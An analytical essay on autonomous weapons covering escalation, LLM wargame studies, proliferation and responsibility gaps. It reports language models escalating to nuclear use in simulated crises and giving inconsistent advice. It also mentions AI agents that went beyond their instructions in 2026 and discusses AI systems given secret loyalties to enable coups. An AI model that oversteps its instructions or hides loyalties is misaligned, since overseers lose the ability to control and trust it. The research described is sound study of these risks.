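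A state could instead build a circuit breaker into its own weapons. Suppose the first navy in the example caps its drones at 20 shots per round unless an officer authorises more. The second navy's drones fire 26 shots in response, and the number of shots per round stops growing. One side can therefore stop the escalation without the other's consent or knowledge.

Under the cap, the first navy keeps losing the exchange by 20 shots to 26, and if the enemy really is attacking, it might lose the battle as a result. It could reduce this risk by capping only counterattacks. Its drones could then shoot down any number of incoming drones but would need an officer's approval to fire at the ship that launched them. This would also confine most of the early damage to machines.

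The cap keeps the fighting from growing but doesn't end it. For the fighting to end, one side has to stop shooting, and the other has to notice the pause and believe it is not a trick. Software makes this harder because nobody can see from outside whether a commander has switched a swarm to a safer mode. Enemies could agree on signals in advance, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on procedures for incidents at sea. They could also keep their swarms further apart, so that they have minutes instead of a fraction of a second to check a suspicious movement.

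### Wargames with people and with language models

No two states have yet confronted each other in a crisis with autonomous swarms, so researchers use simulations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces with advanced autonomous weapons in a future crisis in East Asia. Some players changed the settings on their weapons to show resolve, and the weapons' speed led to unintended escalation.

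The players' behaviour suggests a danger that Altmann and Sauer do not discuss. A leader may switch weapons to a more autonomous mode as a threat, without planning to fight, and then have less control over what happens next. But RAND presented its work as exploratory, and one game cannot show how often this would happen. The people who run a wargame also decide how its imaginary machines behave, so the game is better evidence about human players than about machines.

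In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had each of five large language models play the leaders of eight invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4, are now long out of date.

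*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) is the most useful comparison of language models with people. It gave 214 national security experts and several models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. No newer study seems to have repeated this comparison with current models. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which human players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. The game showed that AI can put pressure on human decision-makers, but it had no human-run Russian side for comparison.

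### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

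At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. (King's College London's announcement of the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for nuclear threats.) No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When a model took a nuclear action, which could be a threat, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

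Payne also added accidents. Each time a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one. The game told only that model that the escalation was accidental. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of the two, it had described its choice as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". These two wars are clear examples of inadvertent escalation, but Payne chose the accident rate, so they do not show how often such accidents would happen in reality.

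Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from theirs. His deadlines also limited the number of turns, which is different from allowing only seconds to think.

The scoring is a bigger problem because it rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that made concessions would therefore usually have been playing badly. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one of them slowly lost territory. Payne treats such restraint as poor strategy, but many people would consider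 it a success to avoid a nuclear explosion in a real crisis.

The study also had no human players, and people playing under the same rules might have used nuclear weapons too. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed.

### When models answer one question at a time

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times by choosing from a short list of options, giving about 380,000 answers in total. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation. When nuclear threats were included, the share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

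Payne's results differ from these partly because they count games instead of individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. But GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, so game length cannot explain the whole difference. The scoring and the hostile opponent probably explain much of the rest.

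The models were also inconsistent. Asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, although only the order of the options had changed. Averaged across models, 31% of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

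Even the language of the question can change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### From simulated choices to real command

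These studies show how models respond to a prompt, not what a state would do in a crisis. Drones typically run narrow software that does not reason about nuclear strategy. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that models already advise human strategists.

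The results are therefore most relevant to AI decision-support systems. Suppose two officers in different headquarters ask the same model how to respond to an attack, and it recommends a nuclear threat to one and negotiations to the other. Each sees a single confident answer and may not realise that the model would have answered differently a minute later. Asking five times would reveal the inconsistency, but staff in a hurry are unlikely to do so. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent on the escalation questions and chose nuclear use most often.

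Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the people they would advise. Experts might also disagree with each other or change their minds from one day to the next. Human wargames are limited too, because players know nobody will die. Either kind of simulation can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is in a real war.

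### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

There is also evidence that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reports wargames in which he gave different groups of players similar crises but varied whether the aircraft the enemy shot down had a crew. Players who lost an uncrewed aircraft responded less forcefully. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

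If machines do the early fighting, leaders may be able to accept losses that would otherwise lead to demands for revenge. This weakens Altmann and Sauer's claim that false alarms between swarms would lead to war. Two swarms could destroy each other over an empty stretch of sea, and both governments might decide not to escalate further.

But Lin-Greenberg's players had time to discuss what to do. Losing a drone calms a crisis only if a person decides on the response, and Altmann and Sauer fear software that responds before anyone can. His result also covers only the loss of a machine, so it doesn't apply if the swarm's first counterattack hits a ship with 200 sailors on board. The result is a good argument for using uncrewed weapons while keeping people in charge of retaliation.

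### States that can afford to wait

Horowitz (2026) thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that states will behave foolishly. The argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* starts from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state whose submarines would survive an attack does not need to launch at the first warning, so it gains little from software that would let it launch faster, and it would still bear the risk that the software makes a mistake. A state therefore has less reason to automate dangerously the more confident it is that it could retaliate.

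He adds that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of how a conflict escalates. Both are reasons to avoid handing nuclear decisions to a machine.

The Soviet Perimeter system may be an example of what happens when that confidence is missing. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and received no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted by automation today, because they may see their nuclear forces as vulnerable. Russia has also shown interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers, perhaps because it considers its conventional forces inferior to America's.

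His argument is therefore most reassuring about the states that were already least worrying. It also depends on a state's confidence that its submarines and mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, which AI could undermine by helping a rival find them. Horowitz considers this difficult because mobile launchers can move before a strike arrives, and underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating. But a government has to guess what its rival can do, so it might lose confidence before the technology works.

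A secure second strike also does little to prevent an accidental battle between conventional forces. A state with invulnerable submarines could still station a swarm next to an enemy fleet. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examined how fast autonomous weapons could affect deterrence and escalation. He notes in the newer paper that a state might fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or allow local commanders to launch. He replies that nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. That is reasonable if the defeat takes days, but less so if the decisive part of the battle takes minutes.

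Horowitz accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. He gives a reason to expect caution from some governments and identifies which ones to worry about. His argument also implies that a state deciding whether to race should expect the harm from escalation to depend partly on how secure its rival feels.

### What Petrov's pause contributed

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that American nuclear missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the false alarm. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine.

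Petrov's case is the best-known argument for keeping a person between a warning and a response, but time was only part of what helped. Petrov later explained that the system showed just five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more. Ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, detected no missiles. He could compare the warning with independent information and with his knowledge of how wars start, and he was willing to contradict the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had neither good independent information nor training that encouraged doubting the system.

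Petrov's single success cannot show how often a human pause works. Even if officers correctly rejected only 5% of false alarms, there would be a 5% chance of success on the one attempt observed. Five successes in five attempts would also have about a 5% chance if officers were right only 55% of the time. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to write about it.

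Another problem with treating Petrov's answer as proof of good judgement is that an officer who always reported a malfunction would also have a perfect record, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or the United States. A useful check must also recognise a real attack, which nobody has ever had to do. Petrov's superiors were a further safeguard, since they might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as genuine.

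The case does show that a pause can prevent a disaster when the person has other evidence and permission to disagree. Software could help create such a pause. Horowitz points out that algorithms might detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to consider it. An extra three minutes would leave the next officer in Petrov's position better placed than he was if leaders used them to check the warning, but worse placed if they used them to launch sooner or dismissed half the watch officers because the system seemed so reliable.

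## Whether autonomy makes force easier to use and available to more actors

Even autonomous weapons that never malfunctioned or escalated a crisis could make violence more common, because they reduce the number of people needed to use force. A leader who can send machines instead of soldiers may start wars she would otherwise have avoided. A ruler who wants to crush a protest may no longer need soldiers who are willing to shoot, and a small armed group may be able to mount attacks that used to take an army.

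### Fewer soldiers at risk, more wars

In 2014 Dmitry Rogozin, then Russia's deputy prime minister, said his country needed war robots "so that our boys do not die". Few people would object to that aim, but the fear of losing soldiers also keeps governments out of wars, and robots would weaken that fear.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that because autonomous weapons can replace soldiers, an attacking state will lose fewer of its own people. Voters turn against wars largely because of such losses, so governments that start wars will face less opposition and will start more of them. The harm from the extra wars could then outweigh the lives saved in each one.

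Autonomous weapons make it easier for a government to win public support for invading a weaker country, because fewer of its own soldiers would die. The invaded country can no longer inflict those losses, so it may turn to terrorism or assassination. Small clashes between states of similar strength also become more likely, and any of them could escalate. War crimes become easier to hide because fewer people are at the front to witness them.

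Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than a conventional war would. Their objection is one of principle, and better software would not answer it, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. The objection is moral because the attacker's victims suffer most, and prudential because the attacker may end up in wars that do it no good.

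A small increase in the number of wars can cancel out the lives saved by using machines. If a typical invasion kills 1,000 of the invader's soldiers and 9,000 other people, saving all the soldiers would reduce the deaths per war from 10,000 to 9,000. Total deaths would still rise if the number of wars increased by more than about 11%. If the invader's soldiers made up half of the dead, the number of wars would have to more than double for total deaths to rise. The argument is therefore strongest for one-sided wars, in which most of the dead are on the other side.

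### Roff's argument from proportionality

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, Roff (2015) applies a similar argument to its hardest case, a state defending itself. State A threatens State D's territory without justification, and D can respond using only autonomous weapons. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war, requires a war to be proportionate, meaning its harms must not outweigh the good it achieves. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Roff counts only goods connected to the just cause, such as keeping D's territory, but counts every foreseeable harm to anyone. D's choice looks easy, because D would lose no soldiers and most of the harm would fall on the aggressor.

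Roff thinks this calculation is wrong because it covers only the first round. The enemy will respond, and if D's machines fail, D may have to send soldiers after all. D should add up the benefits minus the harms over every round, and the war is proportionate only if the total is at least zero.

Roff expects two harms in the later rounds. First, enemies attacked by machines may conclude that the state using the machines does not think their lives are worth risking a soldier for, which would breed hatred and make a negotiated peace less likely. She cites research suggesting that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia helped terrorist groups recruit. Second, other states would acquire autonomous weapons in response, which would make war easier for them too. Roff concludes that even a state with a just cause may have to put its own people in danger before it can fight justly.

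Suppose D's independence is worth 100 units of good. A war with soldiers would do 70 units of harm, leaving a net good of 30. A war with machines would do 20 units of harm in the first round, leaving a net good of 80 before subtracting any later harm from hatred and proliferation. If that later harm exceeds 50 units, D should prefer to send soldiers. If it exceeds 80, the war with machines is disproportionate. Roff calls her argument conjectural and does not estimate the later harm, so she shows that D must consider it but not that it exceeds either threshold.

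Her evidence about hatred also fits her example poorly. She notes that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, and that civil wars end this way less often. She assumes that autonomous weapons would create the kind of hatred found in civil wars, but her example is a war between two states.

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that any military advantage causes resentment, whether it comes from better technology, larger numbers or higher ground. This is a good reply unless machines cause much more resentment than, say, crewed bombers. He adds that a state with a just cause need not care so much about its opponent's opinion. That is less convincing, because Roff's concern is that hatred prolongs the war and kills more people.

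Phillips also doubts that autonomous weapons would lead to more wars, arguing that just war theory permits war only as a last resort and that the countries able to build these weapons are large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. The second claim is less convincing now that Russia and China are developing military autonomy too and the American government treats rapid adoption as a priority. Even in a democracy, voters may pay less attention to a war in which none of their own soldiers die.

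Phillips does accept a different objection. Only a legitimate political authority may start a war, and a system that patrols in peacetime and attacks without human approval could start one that no government had chosen.

### Blanchard and Taddeo's objections

*Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) argues that the principles for starting a war are the wrong tools for judging autonomous weapons. It makes three objections to the argument from proportionality. The first is that nobody can calculate how each war in a series will affect the length and severity of the next. The second is that people on both sides of the debate confuse proportionality, a judgement about a whole war, with precision, a property of a weapon. The third is that new weapons change what war is, so it makes little sense to compare the number of wars before and after their introduction.

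The first objection weakens Roff's conclusion, because she needs to know that the later harms are large. But it equally weakens any confident claim that autonomous weapons would reduce the harm from war. The second objection does not apply to Roff, because her argument does not depend on how precise the weapons are. The third is a problem for anyone who counts wars, but they could count deaths instead.

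Blanchard and Taddeo also discuss the claim that autonomous weapons would tempt leaders to go to war before trying everything else. They reply that such a war would be unjust with or without the weapons, so the leaders would be at fault. They are right about who would be to blame, but they concede that such wars may still happen. A parliament deciding whether to buy the weapons needs to predict what future leaders will do, which may differ from what they should do.

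The Kosovo war of 1999 supports the worry that force becomes easier to use when a state's own side faces little risk. NATO bombed from high altitude to protect its aircrews, which shifted risk onto civilians. Some critics think the war also failed the test of last resort. But NATO used crewed aircraft, so a state does not need autonomy to fight with little risk to its own side.

### What the survey experiments found

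If lower risk makes wars easier to start, people should be more willing to support an attack that endangers no soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke tested this in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Each participant read a mock news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about an attack by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers.

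After adjustment for differences such as age and party, the odds that a participant gave the attack the strongest support were 28% lower when paratroopers carried it out than when drones did. If 40% of people strongly supported the drone strike, about 32% would strongly support the attack by paratroopers. In a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online, who were younger and more liberal than average, the odds were 35 to 37% lower. Support for strikes by drones and by crewed aircraft did not differ significantly in either sample.

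Participants expected more American casualties with paratroopers than with drones, but they did not expect large differences in civilian deaths or the chance of success. This suggests that the risk to soldiers explains much of the difference in support. However, the story about drones told participants that no American personnel would be at risk, which may have drawn their attention to casualties. In another experiment by Walsh and Schulzke, participants chose between pairs of attacks without reading anything about American casualties, and they still preferred drones to ground troops.

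Drones had a modest effect on support compared with other influences. In the choice experiment, a moderate or high chance of success raised support more than replacing ground troops with drones did. Another experiment found no sign that drones made people more willing to support attacks that would probably fail. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones are unlikely to cause a radical increase in support for military operations.

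Even this modest effect may be overstated. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts that would be especially dangerous for ground troops, so participants who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from those who read about paratroopers. When McDonald and Walsh led participants in three new experiments to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops, support for the two did not differ.

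### From remote drones to autonomous weapons

All of these experiments concerned remotely piloted drones, whose pilots are already far from the fighting. Making such a drone autonomous saves few more lives on the attacker's side, so it should add little to public support. Autonomy could still matter if it let a state replace soldiers in jobs that remotely controlled machines cannot do, such as occupying a city while the enemy jams every radio link. Nobody has tested how voters would react to an invasion like that.

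People also dislike autonomous killing, which may offset the appeal of lower risk to soldiers. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey did not vary the risk to soldiers, so it cannot show whether people would drop their objection to save their own side's troops.

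Public opposition to AI-enabled weapons may be fragile. In a Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing them and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which information about targeting risks also affected opinion, with similar results in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

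Surveys of the public could also underestimate the effect, because leaders decide whether to go to war. Walsh and Schulzke cite research suggesting that American officials think the public is more sensitive to casualties than it is. An official who believes this might start a war fought with machines, wrongly assuming that voters would reject one fought with soldiers.

Low risk can also weaken legal limits. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it did not need approval to continue its air campaign in Libya. It argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the relevant law, partly because it involved no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties.

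The survey experiments also measured support for a single new attack, not for a long war. Americans supported the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq at first and turned against them later. If mounting casualties were a major reason, a war fought by machines might go on for much longer before voters demanded an end to it. Autonomy could then have a larger effect on how long wars last than on how many start.

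### Body armour and justified interventions

Body armour, like autonomous weapons, saves soldiers' lives and so makes it easier for a government to go to war. If that counts against autonomous weapons, it seems to count against armour, field hospitals and rescue helicopters too. Yet hardly anyone thinks a government should withhold armour from its soldiers to make itself less willing to fight.

A supporter of the argument could answer that armour also lowers the threshold for using force, but that its benefits are larger. This is consistent, but it means that a lower threshold is only one disadvantage to weigh and not always a sufficient reason to reject a technology. Armour also reduces risk only slightly, so a government that equips its troops well still has to explain deaths to soldiers' families. A machine army could remove that pressure almost entirely.

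More importantly, an army with good armour still needs soldiers, and the government has to recruit them, keep their loyalty and persuade them to fight. If machines replaced most of them, the government could fight with the cooperation of far fewer people. This version of the argument does not apply to armour, or to a few robots that clear mines or carry supplies for a human army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that states never send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. This would preserve some of the political difficulty of going to war, but it would also expose soldiers whom the state may have a duty to protect.

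Fear of casualties can also prevent justified wars. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and the United States soon withdrew from Somalia. In April 1994, at the start of the genocide in Rwanda, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the UN Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270. Hundreds of thousands of people were murdered in the following weeks. Governments might have been less reluctant to intervene if they could have sent machines.

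It is far from certain that autonomous weapons would have helped. The killers often used machetes and lived among their victims, so a machine would have had great difficulty telling killers from victims. But remotely operated vehicles might have guarded a stadium full of refugees, and better machines might do more in the future. Anyone who counts the bad wars prevented by fear of casualties should also count the rescues that the same fear prevents.

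Fear of casualties probably deters states most when they have little at stake, because a government that believes its survival is in danger will fight anyway. Removing this fear would therefore make both humanitarian rescues and minor acts of aggression easier, and a government can easily describe aggression as a rescue. A state with strong courts and an independent press might gain from being able to intervene at less risk to its troops, but it has less reason to welcome the same ability in its rivals.

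### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments also use force against their own citizens. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that weapons that replace soldiers threaten representative government unless safeguards prevent tyrannical use or sabotage.

Soldiers have sometimes stopped a seizure of power by refusing to take part. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. But refusal does not always work. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army removed him, other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

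A coup that depends on fewer people is less likely to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose it needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If machines reduce the number of necessary commanders to two, the chance that both obey is 81%. Real officers watch what others do, so their choices are not independent, and a plotter can replace some of those who refuse. But a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer to persuade and less chance that someone will reveal the plan.

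In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone who builds the systems might give them a secret loyalty that the systems would act on only once the military depended on them. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The first two routes are the most relevant to autonomous weapons.

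In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised the related concern that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

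These arguments seem to have the least evidence behind them. No army today could hold a capital city with machines alone, and drones need people to repair, arm and transport them. Human soldiers are also an imperfect safeguard, since they carry out most coups. A machine that reliably obeyed a lawful civilian government might make it harder for ambitious generals to stage a coup.

Much therefore depends on whose orders the machines obey. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to assist a coup, that independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and that no small group control enough military AI to seize power. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee autonomous weapons.

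Each safeguard has difficulties. A narrow program that recognises tanks cannot assess whether an order is constitutional. Designers could block a weapon from firing inside its own country, but that rule would have stopped Ukraine from using such weapons on its own territory, where it has fought most of its war. A legislature or court could instead hold a code that unlocks the weapons for domestic use. This would help only if the executive could not remove the lock with a software update, so control over updates would have to be divided too.

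Governments may also object to weapons that can refuse orders, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. A military has good reason to want weapons that obey lawful orders, but a president planning a coup would also object to weapons that can refuse. Governments may more readily accept dividing control among several people, because the machine then does not have to judge its orders.

### Commercial parts and small groups

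A state trying to build a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and comparatively easy to monitor. An autonomous drone needs an airframe, a camera, a small computer and software, most of which have civilian uses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the V-Bat, an American military drone that can operate in swarms. Its manufacturer specifies a computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second. American limits on chip exports began at 4,800 trillion, or 48 times as many. Russia's Lancet munition tracked targets with a Western-made Nvidia module.

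Some researchers conclude that restricting chips or civilian research would do little to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. The software for recognising objects and steering robots is widely available, and much of it is free. They think military training data and the models trained on it are scarce, and that governments could protect these more easily.

An army that wants its autonomous weapons to avoid hitting the wrong targets, for example by telling an enemy tank from a friendly one, needs expensive data and years of testing. A group that wants to terrorise a town may not care whom it hits, so it could skip both and use much cruder software. The most indiscriminate forms of autonomy may therefore spread first.

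In the best-known drone attacks by armed groups, people chose the targets. During the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters piloted commercial drones and dropped small bombs from them. Hamas did the same to Israeli observation posts on 7 October 2023. In January 2018, 13 drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. According to Russia, these drones needed no pilot because they used satellite navigation to fly to coordinates chosen before launch. The Houthis in Yemen have sent drones much further in a similar way. By 2025, groups in Mali, Colombia and elsewhere were also using piloted FPV drones.

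These attacks show that armed groups adopt cheap drones quickly, but not that they have adopted autonomous ones. Remote control is good enough against an enemy that cannot jam it. As more armies and police forces acquire jammers, armed groups will have the same reason as Ukraine to add terminal guidance, which is already cheap. A pilot would still choose each target, but the defender could no longer rely on jamming, one of its cheapest ways to stop the attack.

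A reported attack in Libya in 2020 is often cited as the first by a fully autonomous weapon. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces aligned with Libya's UN-recognised government had pursued retreating fighters with drones or with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition. The panel wrote that the systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish that any particular strike was autonomous or that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to authorise attacks.

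Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Kargu-2 can find people by facial recognition and was deployed in Libya. This does not show that anyone used it autonomously there, and they acknowledge that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether operators have used autonomous modes. Even if the attack was autonomous, the report attributed it to a government's side, so it is not evidence that an independent armed group has used such a weapon autonomously.

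One state's restraint would slow this spread only a little, since a group can buy most of the parts from shops. It would mainly affect the supply of better software. Every autonomous drone carries a trained model, and an enemy who recovers the drone might be able to copy the model. A state that sends thousands of drones into battle will probably lose some intact. It can encrypt the models, limit exports and keep its most discriminating software out of weapons that are likely to be captured, though this last measure would leave its most disposable drones the worst at choosing targets.

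## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Besides the harm autonomous weapons might do, another reason for caution is that nobody may deserve the blame when one kills wrongly. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability ahead of an international conference on the weapons in November 2026, according to Anews.

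Suppose a colonel releases a drone to attack armed men in a marked area. Eleven enemy soldiers there are walking toward her lines to surrender, with their rifles held above their heads. The drone's software identifies them as armed men, and the drone kills them all. Nobody ordered or foresaw this. A soldier who recognised the surrender and fired anyway could face trial for a war crime, but it is much less obvious whom to try here.

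### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the best-known case that such gaps rule out autonomous weapons. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin", he argues, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person did it. He later developed the idea of respect into a separate objection, to which *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies. His practical reason is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without knowing who is responsible, and he expects the lack of prosecutions to have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

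Sparrow then asks who could be held responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

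It is more natural to hold the commander responsible, since an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that the same would be true of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, so at some point it becomes unfair to punish her for its choices.

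The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer. That suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine compensation if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

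He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. An army could insist that the commander take the blame anyway, but this would only move the unfairness from the victims to her. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

In Sparrow's own example, the machine recognises that the soldiers are surrendering and bombs them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, whereas the colonel's drone fails to distinguish a surrender from an attack. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that can go astray, so his argument applies fully only to much more sophisticated machines. The general-purpose AI agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026 are somewhat closer to what he had in mind than a drone that recognises armed men.

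### What the colonel knew

Whether anyone is to blame for the eleven deaths depends on what happened before the drone took off.

Suppose the colonel has read the manual's warning that the drone fires on people who hold rifles above their heads, and she has a report that the enemy unit is about to surrender. If she releases the drone anyway, she is clearly to blame, although she did not want to kill anyone who was surrendering and could not have known which soldiers would die.

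Suppose instead that the engineers discovered the fault but left it out of the manual. The colonel had no reason to suspect it, so the blame moves to the engineers. If nobody tested how the drone responds to surrender, the officials who approved it are to blame, because surrender is common in war and they should have thought of it. The colonel shares the blame if she knew this had not been tested.

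Finally, suppose the army staged thousands of surrenders under realistic conditions, and the drone fired wrongly in 5 of every 1,000. The colonel knew this figure, used the drone only where the tests applied and saw no sign that the unit might surrender. In this version, it is hard to name anyone who did wrong.

The drone behaves identically in all four versions, so its autonomy alone does not create a responsibility gap. Sparrow could reply that even the reckless colonel is responsible only for taking a risk, and that the drone still made the choice to kill. But we blame drunk drivers for the deaths they cause, although they choose only to drive. We can fairly blame the colonel because she controlled the decision to release the drone, and how much we blame her can depend on how bad that decision was.

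This reply also seems to work for machines with more independence. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers by pointing to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. Kony did not control each child's actions, but he is responsible for the killings they carried out because he gave weapons to people who lacked the competence to use them properly. An officer who releases a machine that nobody can control would be negligent for the same reason.

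### Tolerable failure rates

Wrongful killings are harder for Sparrow's critics to address when the weapon was thoroughly tested, because every individual seems to have acted well. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible.

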